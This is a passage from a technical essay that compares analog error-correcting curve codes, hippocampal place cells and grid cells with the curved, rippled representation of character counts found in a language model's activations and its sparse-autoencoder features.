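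mean squared error ≈ σ²/|x′(u)|².

The inverse of this quantity is the Fisher information. When noise is weak, doubling the speed cuts the squared error to a quarter, and bending the curve without stretching it leaves the error unchanged. *Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Analog Point-to-Point Communications* (Floor and Ramstad, 2009) includes the point about bending in its general theory of these codes. If u covers a range R at constant speed, the speed is the curve's length L divided by R. The squared error is then σ²R²/L², which depends only on L when σ and R are fixed.

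### Folds and jumps

The signal's power is limited, so the curve must stay inside a ball. The curve in Shannon's first example starts on one coordinate axis, follows a quarter circle to the next axis, then another to the third, and so on. Frequency modulation works roughly like this. Each added coordinate lengthens the curve, but it could be much longer if it wound back and forth through the inside of the ball.

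A curve that winds like this must come close to itself. *Threshold Effects in Parameter Estimation as Phase Transitions in Statistical Mechanics* (Merhav, 2010) describes how two values that are far apart can then have points that are close together. Engineers call the neighbouring stretches of the curve folds. If noise moves a point past the midpoint between two folds, the receiver decodes it to the wrong fold, and a small displacement causes a large error in the value.

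Kotelnikov separated these jumps from the small local errors. If another fold passes at distance D, the noise has to exceed D/2 in its direction to cause a jump. The probability of this is Q(D/2σ), where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Adding up the folds, which are at distances Dⱼ and represent values uⱼ, gives

mean squared error ≈ σ²/|x′(u)|² + Σ Q(Dⱼ/2σ)(uⱼ − u)².

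The first term is the local error and the second is the jump error. Q(t) shrinks faster than exponentially as t grows, so the jump error is negligible at low noise but comes to dominate within a narrow range of noise levels as noise increases. This is called the threshold effect, and Shannon argued that it affects any system that tries to make full use of extra dimensions. A straight line has no threshold because it has no folds.

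The transition is abrupt only when the number of dimensions is very large. Merhav explains that a large noise component in any one direction is exponentially unlikely, so a jump becomes likely suddenly only if there are exponentially many directions in which noise could cause one. A code in four or six dimensions gets worse more gradually.

### A winding curve against a circle

Consider the curve

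x(u) = (cos u, sin u, cos 5u, sin 5u)/√2.

Every point on the curve is at distance one from the origin. The squared speed is (1 + 25)/2 = 13, so the speed is about 3.6 and one full loop is about 22.7 long. A plain circle of radius one has speed 1 and length 6.3. The circle needs only two coordinates, and using all four wouldn't make it longer, because repeating the circle in both pairs and dividing by √2 leaves the speed at 1.

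The squared distance between the points for u and u + δ is 2 − cos δ − cos 5δ. After a fifth of a turn, cos 5δ is back at 1 and the squared distance is 2 − 0.309 − 1 = 0.691. The next fold is closest slightly earlier, at δ = 1.219, where the squared distance is 2 − 0.345 − 0.982 = 0.673 and the distance is 0.82. The fold on the other side, at δ = −1.219, is just as close.

With noise of standard deviation 0.1 per coordinate, the local error is 0.01/13 = 0.00077. A jump requires a displacement of 0.41, or 4.1 standard deviations, which has a probability of 0.00002. The two folds add 2 × 0.00002 × 1.219² ≈ 0.00006, for a total error of 0.00083. The circle's error is 0.01, twelve times as large.

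When the noise level is 0.2, a jump requires noise of only 2.05 standard deviations and has a probability of 0.020. The local error has grown fourfold and the jump error about a thousandfold.

| Noise per coordinate | Winding curve: local error | Winding curve: jump error | Winding curve: total | Plain circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0002 | none | 0.0002 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 0.010 |
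| 0.15 | 0.0017 | 0.0093 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| 0.20 | 0.0031 | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.040 |

The circle becomes the better code once noise exceeds about 0.17. With 150 counts spread around the loop and noise of 0.1, the typical error is 0.7 counts on the winding curve and 2.4 on the circle, but a jump on the winding curve causes an error of 29 counts.

In the similarity matrix, a fold at distance 0.82 appears as a positive band with a similarity of 0.66. The positive rings in Haiku's similarity matrices are also folds, and we can read from the height of a ring how much noise would cause a jump there.

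### Packing a tube

To keep the folds apart, we can surround the curve with a tube of radius r and require that the tube never overlaps itself. Then r can't exceed half the distance between folds or the radius of the curve's tightest bend. In the example, these are 0.41 and 0.73, so r can be at most 0.41.

The tube's volume is its length times its cross-section, and it has to fit in a ball of radius 1 + r. In four dimensions, the example's tube fills about 34% of that ball, so a curve with an equally thick tube could be at most about three times as long. Two extra dimensions would raise this limit tenfold, which is the main advantage of using more dimensions.

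Buvarp, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Constant Curvature Curve Tube Codes for Low-Latency Analog Error Correction*, searched for the densest tubes around bounded screw lines. In four dimensions, with frequencies 1 and 2, they found circle radii of 0.82 and 0.58. The resulting curve has a speed of only 1.4, but its tube radius is 0.82, twice that of the winding curve. It halves the plain circle's error at every noise level in the table. The best curve depends on the noise level, since this one is worse than the winding curve at 0.1 but much better at 0.2.

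Their six-dimensional result is relevant to the claim that rippled curves are optimal. With frequencies 1, 2 and 3, the search gave radii of 0.58, 0.65 and 0.49. The low-rank approximation to a triangular band of similarities, without its constant term, has radii of 0.61, 0.58 and 0.53. Both curves have a speed of about 2.1 and, by the tube formula, a tube radius of about 0.73. Here, least squares on a similarity matrix produces an almost equally good analog code, even though it includes no noise or decoder.

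However, this holds only if the three slowest harmonics are the right ones to use. Buvarp and colleagues found that a curve with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 packs more densely. With equal radii, it has a speed of 3.4 and a tube radius of 0.62. Its squared error is less than half that of the slower curve at noise 0.15, but higher at 0.2. When the noise is low enough, a code designed for accuracy would therefore skip some of the slow harmonics that low-rank approximation keeps.

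### Spirals and tori

In two dimensions, the usual choice is a double Archimedean spiral, with one arm for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. In *Hybrid Digital-Analog Source-Channel Coding with One-to-Three Bandwidth Expansion*, Abou Saleh, Alajaji and Chan make the angle grow as the square root of the number, which keeps the speed roughly constant as the spiral widens. They choose the gap between the arms that minimises the sum of the local and jump errors for a given noise level. For uniformly distributed numbers, the error is at most about six times a theoretical lower limit.

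They also replaced the nearest-point receiver with one that averages all possible values, weighted by their probability given the received point. This minimises the mean squared error and helps most when noise is strong, because the receiver averages over two equally plausible folds instead of picking one. But at high noise, the spiral with this receiver does only about as well as a simple linear code.

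In higher dimensions, many constructions use a torus. Two angles, u and 5u, on circles of radius 1/√2 determine each point on the winding curve. All possible pairs of angles form a torus, which unrolls into a flat square with sides of 4.44 and an area of 19.7. On the square, the curve becomes a set of parallel stripes with a total length of 22.7. The stripes are evenly spaced, so the gap between them is 19.7/22.7 = 0.87. The straight-line distance between them through four-dimensional space is 0.82. A curve twice as long on the same torus would have half the gap.

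Vaishampayan and Costa (2003), in *Curves on a sphere, shift-map dynamics, and error control*, built codes from curves that follow a linear law of motion, x′ = Ax, where A generates a rotation. These curves are bounded screw lines, and each stays on a single torus, leaving most of the sphere empty. Campello, Torezzan and Costa (2013), in *Curves on Flat Tori and Analog Source-Channel Codes*, therefore divided the range of the number among several tori and put a separate curve on each. In six dimensions, with six tori, the new code's simulated error at low noise was about a twentieth of the older code's, and the threshold was at the same noise level. With other settings, the new code matched the older code's error at low noise and tolerated about three times the noise variance before the threshold.

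These gains require giving up continuity, since adjacent numbers can belong to different tori. Campello and colleagues also use only 70% to 80% of each loop, to keep the two ends of a range apart on a closed curve. Using 80% lowers the speed by a fifth and raises the local error by 56%. A code for character counts has to accept a similar loss.

### Where to stretch the curve

If all values are equally common, the local error is lowest at constant speed, as Campello and colleagues prove for their curves. If some values are more common than others, the curve should run faster through the common ones. Let p(u) be the probability density of the values and s(u) the speed. We minimise the average of 1/s², which is ∫ p(u)/s(u)² du, for a fixed length ∫ s(u) du. At the optimum, moving a little length from one place to another can't lower this average, so p/s³ must be the same everywhere. The best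 speed is therefore proportional to the cube root of p, so a value that is eight times as common gets twice the speed.

This could explain part of the dilation in Haiku. Every line passes through the low counts, but only long lines reach the high ones. In the test text with 28 widths, every width allows a count of 15 but only one allows 150. The cube-root rule would make the curve about three times as fast at 15 as at 150, so the tuning curves would be correspondingly narrower at 15. Haiku didn't learn its code from this text, so the factor of three is only illustrative, but the rule does predict the direction of the dilation.

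Floor and Ramstad extend the theory to several numbers sent together, where the curve becomes a surface. They prove that the local error is lowest when the directions on the surface that correspond to different numbers are at right angles. Haiku's nearly perpendicular curves for the characters remaining and the length of the next word fit this rule.

They also give conditions for a mapping to reach the theoretical limit. It should look flat at the scale of the noise, stretch all values equally, keep its folds far enough apart and fill the available space. For a Gaussian-distributed number sent through N coordinates, the limit is the number's variance divided by (1 + P/σ²)ᴺ, where P is the average squared value of a coordinate and σ² is the noise variance per coordinate. With six coordinates, vectors of typical length one and σ = 0.1, the limit is about one part in 30 million of the number's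 variance, compared with about one part in 100 for a straight line.

But the proof only works when the mapping encodes many numbers jointly and the number of dimensions grows to infinity. The doctoral thesis *On the Design and Analysis of Shannon-Kotel'nikov Mappings for Joint-Source-Channel Coding* (2007) reports that no known nonlinear mapping reaches the limit. In the 2022 revision of their paper, Floor and Ramstad still describe the theory as incomplete, and most of it assumes low noise.

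A smooth curve isn't necessarily the right kind of code. Merhav (2023), in *Trade-offs Between Weak-Noise Performance and Probability of Anomaly in Parameter Estimation*, studied codes that repeatedly stretch a number and keep only the fractional part. One of them doubles the number each time, so 0.3 becomes 0.6, then 0.2, then 0.4. At low noise, sending these values is less accurate than sending the corresponding digits, which for doubling are the number's binary digits. With enough transmissions, sending the digits brings the low-noise error as close as desired to the best possible.

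The scrambled six-dimensional code described earlier is a small digital code of this sort. Buvarp and colleagues defend analog codes mainly because they cause less delay. The best digital codes have to collect hundreds or thousands of times as many numbers before sending anything. A network that stores one count at one token can't encode many counts together, but it doesn't need to, because the count has only 150 possible values. Optimal coding of a single number still doesn't by itself explain why Haiku's code is smooth.

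### Noise and readout in a network

The geometry carries over directly to activation space, but the noise differs. In a radio receiver, noise is random and about equally strong in every direction. In a network, much of it is interference from other features, which depends on the text and can point mostly in a few directions. Noise perpendicular to both the curve and the lines between its folds does no harm, so a network can protect a count by keeping interference from other features in those perpendicular directions.

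Interference can also make jumps far more common than the Gaussian formula predicts. Suppose another feature is active at 1% of tokens and moves the vector by 0.5 towards the next fold of the winding curve. It causes a jump whenever it is active, because 0.5 is more than 0.41. Its mean squared displacement is 0.0025, but Gaussian noise with the same mean square in that direction (a standard deviation of 0.05) would almost never cause a jump. A network with sparse interference should therefore keep its folds further apart than it would for Gaussian noise of the same variance. This may matter less for Haiku's counts if, as Gurnee and colleagues argue, other features have little room in the count subspace.

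Some errors arise before the model encodes the count on the curve. If earlier layers miscount and write the vector for 41 instead of 42, the point lies exactly on the curve but in the wrong place, and stretching the curve cannot correct it. Haiku's probe error of 5 characters could come from such miscounts, from noise around the curve, or from both.

Measurements on Llama-3.1-8B give a rough estimate of the noise around a curve. Todd and colleagues found that an ideal helix accounts for 69% of the variance in three probe directions. If the other 31% were noise spread evenly over the three directions, the noise per coordinate would be √(0.31/0.69/3) ≈ 0.39 times the curve's typical distance from its centre. According to the two-term formula, even the gentle curve with frequencies 1 and 2 would then do worse than a plain circle. The real noise is lower, because part of the 31% comes from the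 helix fitting the data poorly. Still, tight winding would help little in a network with noise near this level.

The last difference is the decoder. A network usually reads a vector through a linear map, sometimes followed by a softmax, rather than searching for the nearest point on a curve. The two methods can give the same answer if all the count vectors x_c have length one. The squared distance from a received vector y to x_c is then |y|² + 1 − 2y·x_c, so the nearest vector is the one with the largest inner product. Merhav shows that, for signals of equal energy in Gaussian noise, the probabilities of the possible values are a softmax of such scores. For equally likely counts, the scores are y·x_c/σ², where σ² is the noise variance. A sharper softmax approaches the maximum likelihood choice, and a flatter one spreads weight across more values.

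The 150-way probes have this form, so in principle they could decode the count optimally. But there is no evidence that Haiku itself has a separate output for each of the 150 counts. Its attention heads apply softmax over earlier tokens, and its final softmax chooses the next token. In between, a layer may read only a few weighted sums. Noise changes a weighted sum w·y by an amount with standard deviation |w|σ, which grows in proportion to σ, with no threshold. The threshold effect can appear only where a later step turns such sums into a choice, such as whether to predict a newline.

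## Tuning curves, Fisher information and place cells

Neuroscientists usually describe a neural code for a quantity one neuron at a time. A rat's hippocampus, for example, contains place cells, each of which fires mostly when the rat is in one area. On a straight track the rat's position is a single number, and a place cell's tuning curve gives its average firing rate at each position. The curve is typically a bump that peaks at the cell's preferred position.

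Here are the firing rates, in spikes per second, of three idealised place cells with peaks at 20, 40 and 60 cm:

| Rat's position | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 20.0 | 8.2 | 0.6 |
| 30 cm | 16.0 | 16.0 | 2.7 |
| 40 cm | 8.2 | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| 50 cm | 2.7 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 60 cm | 0.6 | 8.2 | 20.0 |

Each column of the table is a tuning curve. Each row is a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and these points trace a curve as the rat runs. The tuning curves and the curve in activity space therefore show the same data, read by column or by row. *Are single-peaked tuning curves tuned for speed rather than accuracy?* (Lenninger, Skoglund and colleagues, 2023) shows both for a pair of neurons.

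Real populations have many more cells. Suppose their peaks are close together and evenly spaced, and every bump is a Gaussian with standard deviation w. The inner product of the responses at two positions a distance d apart is then proportional to exp(−d²/4w²). It depends only on d, so away from the ends of the track the curve is nearly a screw line. The similarity matrix has a single band and no ringing.

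### Fisher information

The local error of an analog code, σ²/|x′|², is a special case of a more general limit. Let p(r|u) be the probability of the response r when the encoded value is u. The Fisher information is

J(u) = E[(d log p(r|u)/du)²],

where E is the average over responses to the same u. It is large if a small change in u makes the observed response much more or less probable. The Cramér–Rao bound says that an unbiased estimator, one whose average guess is right for every u, has a variance of at least 1/J(u).

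For independent Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every neuron, log p(r|u) is a constant minus Σ(rᵢ − fᵢ(u))²/2σ², where fᵢ is the tuning curve of neuron i. Its derivative is Σ(rᵢ − fᵢ)fᵢ′/σ². Squaring and averaging removes the cross terms, because the errors of different neurons are independent, and leaves

J = Σ fᵢ′²/σ² = |x′|²/σ².

Fisher information is therefore the squared speed of the curve divided by the noise variance. A neuron contributes most on the steep flanks of its bump and nothing at the peak, where the slope is zero. If the neurons have different noise variances, each neuron's squared slope is divided by its own variance before summing. *Continuous flash suppression of neural responses and population orientation coding* uses this version for neurons in macaque visual cortex.

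Spikes are better described by Poisson noise, in which the variance of a count equals its mean. Over an observation time T, neuron i produces Tfᵢ spikes on average, and the same steps give

J = T Σ fᵢ′²/fᵢ.

This is also a squared speed if we plot the curve in the coordinates 2√(Tfᵢ) instead of the firing rates.

When noise is correlated across neurons, its direction also matters. For a linear readout, *Measuring Fisher Information Accurately in Correlated Neural Populations* defines the information as the inverse variance of the best unbiased linear estimate. Noise that shifts the population's activity along its curve, as if the rat were 3 cm further on, limits the precision of this estimate no matter how many cells there are. Miscounts in a language model limit precision in the same way.

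### How wide should a tuning curve be?

Suppose 100 place cells cover a two-metre track, each with a width w of 15 cm and a peak rate of 20 spikes per second. Together they produce about 38 spikes in a tenth of a second. Each spike comes from a cell whose peak is typically within 15 cm of the rat, so averaging the 38 peak locations gives an error of about 15/√38 = 2.4 cm. The Poisson formula gives the same result. The population gives a much more precise estimate of the rat's position than any single cell does.

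In one dimension, halving the tuning width w halves the number of spikes but makes each spike twice as precise, so the error falls to 1.7 cm. On a two-dimensional floor with a fixed density of cells, halving the width leaves only a quarter of the spikes, which exactly cancels the gain in precision. In three dimensions only an eighth remain, and the error grows. *Neuronal Tuning* (Zhang and Sejnowski, 1999) shows that, for general tuning shapes and noise distributions, the squared error is proportional to w²⁻ᴰ, where D is the number of encoded quantities.

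However, the rule changes width and steepness together, because a narrower bump also has steeper flanks, as Bethge (2003) points out in *Codes and Goals of Neuronal Representations*. With flat-topped bumps, the bump's width w and the length d of its sloping part can vary separately. Under additive Gaussian noise, J is then proportional to wᴰ⁻¹/d, so for a single encoded number (D = 1) only the steepness matters.

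Narrower tuning is not always better. According to *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, very narrow curves with too little overlap make a code much worse. Pouget et al. (1999), in *Narrow vs Wide Tuning Curves*, conclude that when noise is correlated, the better width depends on the covariance of the noise.

Time matters as well. Bethge, Rotermund and Pawelzik (2002), in *Optimal Short-Term Population Coding*, showed that the best width of a Gaussian tuning curve depends on how long the decoder can observe the neurons. Bethge's thesis gives figures for a number between 0 and 1 when each neuron produces at most about one spike on average:

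| Neurons | Best width by Fisher information | Width with the smallest actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

With 100 neurons and a width of 0.004, the whole population produces about one spike on average, and none on 37% of trials. The decoder then has to guess, with a mean squared error of about 1/12. These silent trials alone raise the average squared error to about 0.03, compared with the 0.00002 predicted from Fisher information. At a width of 0.04 there are about ten spikes, and the actual error is 0.0002. *Reassessing optimal neural population codes with neurometric functions* later reached the same conclusion for telling two values apart as well as for estimating one.

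A limit on energy use can also favour narrow tuning. For flat-topped curves with steep flanks and at most about one spike per neuron, Bethge found that the actual error barely changed over a wide range of widths. When he limited the average firing rate to a twentieth of the maximum, a narrow width was clearly best. Place fields may therefore be narrow more to save energy on spikes than to improve precision.

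### When Fisher information misleads

Fisher information depends only on the tuning curves close to the true value, so it doesn't reflect whether a distant value produces nearly the same response. Bethge gives an extreme example with two neurons encoding a number x between 0 and 1. One fires at a rate proportional to x². The other fires at a rate proportional to the square of the fractional part of ωx, so its tuning curve repeats ω times over the range. If both have a maximum mean count of one spike, the Fisher information is J = 4(ω² + 1), which grows without limit as ω increases.

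For ω = 100, the predicted squared error is 0.000025. The actual error stays above 0.06 for every ω ≥ 1, hardly better than the 0.083 from guessing without any neurons. In square-root coordinates, the code for ω = 100 consists of 100 parallel strokes, 0.02 apart, across a square with sides of length 2. The noise has a standard deviation of roughly 1, so increasing ω only adds folds that are too close together to distinguish.

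Large errors can also occur without close folds. Lenninger and colleagues simulated 600 neurons, each with a single-peaked tuning curve and a background rate of 2 spikes per second. For about the first 50 milliseconds, the error was well above the Cramér–Rao bound, and early on some estimates landed anywhere in the stimulus range. In ten milliseconds this population produces about 12 background spikes, which carry no information about the stimulus. With longer observation, the spikes driven by the stimulus become easier to distinguish from this background.

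The error predicted from Fisher information can also be too high. Suppose each neuron's rate rises over its own short part of the range and then stays at its maximum. If the rise follows a square law, the code is optimal by Fisher information among codes with rising curves. If it follows a cube law, each curve is too flat at the start of its rise, and the average predicted error is infinite. Bethge found that the actual errors of the two codes were very similar at about one spike per neuron. The Cramér–Rao bound applies only to unbiased estimators, and a biased one can have a smaller error.

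### Ten features for 150 counts

Gurnee and colleagues compare Haiku's sparse count features to place cells on a track. They averaged each dictionary feature's activation at each character count and looked for smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count. They found ten such features, with overlapping bumps that cover the whole range. Two of them are active on "called", the last token before the missing "aluminum". One responds at roughly 35 to 55 characters and the other at roughly 45 to 65. The true count is 42, just below the second range, so these ranges are approximate.

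Most counts activate two neighbouring features, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. As the count grows, one activation falls and the other rises, roughly like a cosine and a sine, so the weighted sum of their decoder vectors moves along an arc. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the activation vectors from these ten features alone, the average reconstruction followed the original curve closely, with slight kinks near the features' directions.

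In principle, overlapping bumps allow a reading much finer than their spacing, as in the rat example, but the probes after layer 1 show little sign of this. Ten features over 150 counts are about 15 characters apart on average, so choosing the nearest peak would give a typical error of 4.3 characters. The probes have an error of 5. The smooth average curve could support a finer reading, but noise at individual tokens prevents it.

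Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of three sizes and found bumps with very similar positions and widths, which suggests that the number ten comes from Haiku and not from the dictionary. A larger dictionary might have divided the curve into ever more pieces, since each extra piece reduces the reconstruction error. They did see some splitting. Three features cover about the same counts, around 20 to 45, but one responds at all line widths, another prefers long lines, and the third prefers tokens near the end of the line.

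This comparison varies the number of features available. The width of a bump may also depend on how many features the dictionary can use at once, for the same reason that a limit on spikes favours narrow tuning in neurons. A stronger test would vary both numbers.

### Why the bumps widen

Haiku's features cover increasingly wide ranges as the count grows, and Gurnee and colleagues liken this dilation to the way brains represent numbers. Under the Weber–Fechner law, the smallest noticeable difference is proportional to the quantity, so telling 10 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 100 from 120. A population code has this property if its tuning curves widen in proportion to the preferred number, which gives them equal widths on a logarithmic scale. Time cells fire at particular moments after an event, and those that fire later also have wider tuning curves.

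Haiku's dilation seems too mild to follow this law strictly. If ten features had peaks evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 150 characters, each peak would be 1.74 times the previous one. Five would be below 10 characters, and a peak at 45 would be followed by one near 78. The two features active in the "aluminum" text instead have centres near 45 and 55.

Haiku's counting method could produce a milder widening. Its early attention heads estimate the count mainly from the number of tokens and their average length, then adjust it for longer or shorter tokens. If each token adds an independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the count, so it is about 3.2 times as large at 150 characters as at 15. The cube-root rule for analog codes also gave a factor of about three for the test text, while the Weber–Fechner law gives ten. Measuring the widths at 15 and 150 characters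 could therefore rule out the strict Weber–Fechner law, but would hardly distinguish accumulated token error from the cube-root rule.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line also anchors the features, which could explain why different dictionaries place their bumps in the same positions. On a circle, by contrast, a set of evenly spaced bumps can be rotated by any amount without making the reconstruction worse.

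### Negative lobes

A neuron can't fire at a negative rate, so the response vectors of place cells never have negative inner products unless you subtract the mean first. A weighted sum of the coordinates of a rippled curve can easily be negative, and this is the main difference between Haiku's code and a population of place cells.

The earlier six-dimensional code with three equal harmonics shows how one can resemble the other. If 150 counts go once around the circle, the inner product between two counts' vectors falls to −0.44 when the counts are about 31 apart. As in the five-dimensional example, a rectifier with a threshold can remove everything except the central bump. A threshold of 0.63 leaves a bump about 20 counts wide, similar to the features in the "aluminum" text.

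The encoder in Haiku's dictionary works in much the same way. It computes a weighted sum for each feature and sets the result to zero if it is below a threshold. The feature activations can therefore have bumps even if no single coordinate of the residual stream has a bump-shaped tuning curve. The ten activations are never negative, and two distant counts with no active features in common have similarity zero. Multiplying the activations by the decoder vectors puts the counts back into about six dimensions, where the similarity between two counts oscillates with the distance between them.

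A neuron could represent a negative lobe by firing below a baseline rate, but a baseline requires extra spikes and, under Poisson noise, adds variance. The hippocampus has many cells and doesn't have to fit a rat's position into six dimensions. Place cells are therefore good evidence that a band of similar neighbours is useful, but not evidence of ringing.

### Sparse autoencoders on curves

Haiku's dictionary is closely related to a sparse autoencoder, and both allow only non-negative weights on their learned directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways such a method can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the curve's subspace, and the same group is active at every point. In shattering, different directions cover separate stretches of the curve. In dilution, many redundant directions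 overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

Capturing a curve can require more directions when their weights must be non-negative. Two directions can then reach only the wedge between them, so a circle around the origin needs at least three, even though it lies in a plane. A curve that surrounds the origin in six dimensions needs at least seven. Haiku's ten features are not far above that minimum, but only two or three are active at once, so they tile the curve locally.

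Bhalla and colleagues tested their categories on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. They embedded 48 shapes, including circles, helices and spheres, in 128 dimensions and added a few of them together in each example. Capture worked best when the autoencoder could use about four directions at a time. Allowing fewer led to shattering and allowing more led to dilution, so the kind of result depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

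They then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For curves such as days, ages and temperatures, reconstruction kept improving well past the number of directions the curve's subspace requires, which they classify as dilution. The contrast with Haiku's tidy set of ten could come from the model, the dictionary or the quantity, since all three differ between the studies.

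Finding the features that belong to one curve is also difficult. Grouping them by decoder vector similarity worked poorly in Llama. Ringing would cause the same problem in Haiku, because features from different parts of the count curve can point in unrelated or opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which features are active together and which exclude each other. Features that are never active together can still belong to the same curve.

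More features help approximate a bend. If straight segments replace a smooth curve, doubling their number cuts the largest gap to about a quarter. On a surface, halving the size of the pieces in both directions takes four times as many pieces, so the error falls more slowly as the dictionary grows. For a given number of pieces, a sharper bend leaves a larger gap.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in 150 artificial manifolds. Intrinsic dimension governed how quickly larger dictionaries reduced the error, and curvature governed the error that remained at the largest size. They also analysed 844 published autoencoders for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, and found that a layer's geometry helped predict how much a larger dictionary would improve reconstruction. Those measurements describe all the activations in a layer together, so they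 can't show how well a dictionary represents any one number.

Llama's features for years also differ from Haiku's count features. In most of the autoencoders that Bhalla and colleagues trained, some features carry information about the decade and others respond to the last digit. A last-digit feature peaks every ten years, so it can't identify a year unless another feature supplies the decade.

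## Periodic codes at several scales: grid cells and their capacity

Llama's features for the last digit of a year respond at regular intervals, and some neurons in the brain respond at regular intervals in space. These neurons, called grid cells, each fire whenever a rat is near any point of a triangular lattice covering the floor. They lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, the main cortical input to the hippocampus. Because each cell fires in so many places, its activity alone is weak evidence of where the rat is.

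Grid cells form groups called modules. Cells in the same module have lattices with the same spacing (the period) and orientation, but the lattices are shifted relative to each other, so different cells are active at different locations and together they cover the whole space. Stensola, Stensola and colleagues (2012), in *The entorhinal grid map is discretized*, recorded 968 grid cells in 15 rats and found that the period jumps from one module to the next instead of growing smoothly. One rat had four modules, with periods of about 39, 48, 65 and 98 cm. Modules can also respond independently. When the researchers moved one wall of a familiar box inwards, the grids with the smallest period hardly changed, while the larger ones shrank with the box.

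On a two-dimensional floor, a module encodes two phases, one for each direction of its lattice. Two phases define a point on a torus. *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells* (Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues, 2022) reports this shape in the joint activity of a module's cells.

### Position as a set of remainders

*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) develops the theory in one dimension, where it is easier to follow. On a line, a module with period λ gives the position x modulo λ, the remainder after dividing x by λ. So positions x, x + λ and x + 2λ all produce the same activity in that module.

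Several modules together can resolve the ambiguity. Take whole-number positions and periods of 3, 5 and 7. Position 52 has the remainders 1, 2 and 3, and no other position from 0 to 104 has all three. In general, if the remainders are a, b and c, the position is

x = 70a + 21b + 15c, modulo 105.

The formula works because 70 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5 or 7. Similarly, 21 leaves 1 when divided by 5 and 0 when divided by 3 or 7, and 15 leaves 1 when divided by 7 and 0 when divided by 3 or 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, periods with no common factors can distinguish a number of positions equal to their product, here 3 × 5 × 7 = 105.

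By the same formula, if the remainder for period 7 is 4 instead of 3, the estimate moves from 52 to 67. A remainder that is one too high moves the estimate to 73 for period 5 and to 17 for period 3. Even the smallest possible error in a single phase therefore shifts the position by at least 15. Such jumps between distant folds of the curve cause the threshold effect in analog codes.

### How far the code reaches

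With periods of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19, the remainders distinguish more than a million positions. But real periods aren't whole numbers, and neurons encode each phase only approximately. Fiete and colleagues illustrate the effect with periods of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 cm. The combination of phases doesn't repeat exactly for more than 23 metres, but at 108 cm all three are within 1 cm of their starting values, so a decoder with an uncertainty of 1 cm can't distinguish that position from the start.

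They therefore calculated the range numerically, assuming that each phase is uncertain by a fixed fraction of its period. The range still grew exponentially with the number of modules. Twelve modules with evenly spaced periods from 30 to 74 cm and an uncertainty of one fifth of a period covered about 2,000 metres at a resolution of 6 cm. They estimated that a rat would need about 50,000 grid cells to cover a square with sides of 2,000 metres. With idealised place cells it would need about 10 billion, but the rat hippocampus has only about a million neurons.

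The range depends heavily on the number of modules. Stensola and colleagues found at most four or five in any rat, but their recordings covered no more than half of the relevant axis of the entorhinal cortex. By extrapolation, they expect fewer than ten in total. With eight modules, the growth rate that Fiete and colleagues fitted gives a range of only about 40 metres. Rats forage over distances of 100 metres to a kilometre, so they may have too few modules to achieve the large range that the code allows.

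### Using spare range to correct errors

A decoder can detect errors in a code whose range is much larger than the animal needs. Fiete and colleagues give an example with periods of 15, 17, 19 and 22, for a rat that stays between positions 0 and 250. Any two phases are enough to identify a position in that range. If one phase slips by one step, the four together give a position beyond 20,000, far outside the rat's range. The decoder can find the faulty phase by leaving out one at a time, because the remaining three give a position between 0 and 250 only when the faulty one is left out.

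Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) developed this idea for noisy neurons. In the supporting information, they plot the phases of N modules as a point in an N-dimensional cube. As the rat runs, the point traces parallel lines through the cube, re-entering on the opposite side whenever a phase wraps around. If the rat uses only a small part of the possible range, the lines can stay far apart, and a decoder can remove most of the noise by moving a noisy point to the nearest line.

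Noise along a line remains, but it corresponds to only a small distance on the ground. A phase error of 1% is 0.5 cm for a period of 50 cm, but 3 metres for a single set of place-like bumps that covers 300 metres. If both codes have the same number of neurons and their bumps fill the same fraction of a period, the grid code's Fisher information is larger by the square of the ratio of range to period, here 600² = 360,000. This comparison slightly overstates the grid code's advantage, because the grid code gives up some local precision to correct large errors.

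Small errors accumulate when a rat tracks its position by adding up its own movements. Sreenivasan and Fiete illustrated this by encoding the brightness of each pixel in an image, adding noise, decoding it, and repeating the process 20 times. The final image was close to the original with the grid code but badly degraded with the single-bump code.

This argument is weaker once the decoder's neurons are counted. Sreenivasan and Fiete's model reads the grid code with place-like cells, whose number grows in proportion to the range. If the single-bump code gets an equal number of extra neurons, the grid code loses its exponential advantage, though for realistic numbers of cells and a range of 300 metres, the grid code's error would still be about 40 to 50 times smaller. Sreenivasan and Fiete also object to counting the decoder's neurons against the grid code alone, because a separate readout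 helps both codes by combining the position signal with what the rat already knows, such as its direction of travel. In their simulation, the single-bump code did better with such a readout than with the same number of neurons added to the code itself.

### Nested periods and resolution

Periods can also divide up a fixed range, as the hands of a clock do. The hour hand gives a rough time, and the minute hand refines it but is ambiguous on its own. Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Optimal Population Codes for Space*, contrast this nested code with the remainder code. The nested code is best for resolution, while periods without a common multiple are best for range. A small change in one period can greatly reduce the range. Periods of 12 and 17 distinguish 204 positions, but periods of 12 and 18 distinguish only 36.

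A second paper by the same researchers, *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential* (2012), calculates how much precision nesting provides. Suppose a module can locate the rat to within a fraction 1/√J of its period, where J is its Fisher information for a period of one. The next period should then be

λₖ₊₁ = Cλₖ/√J,

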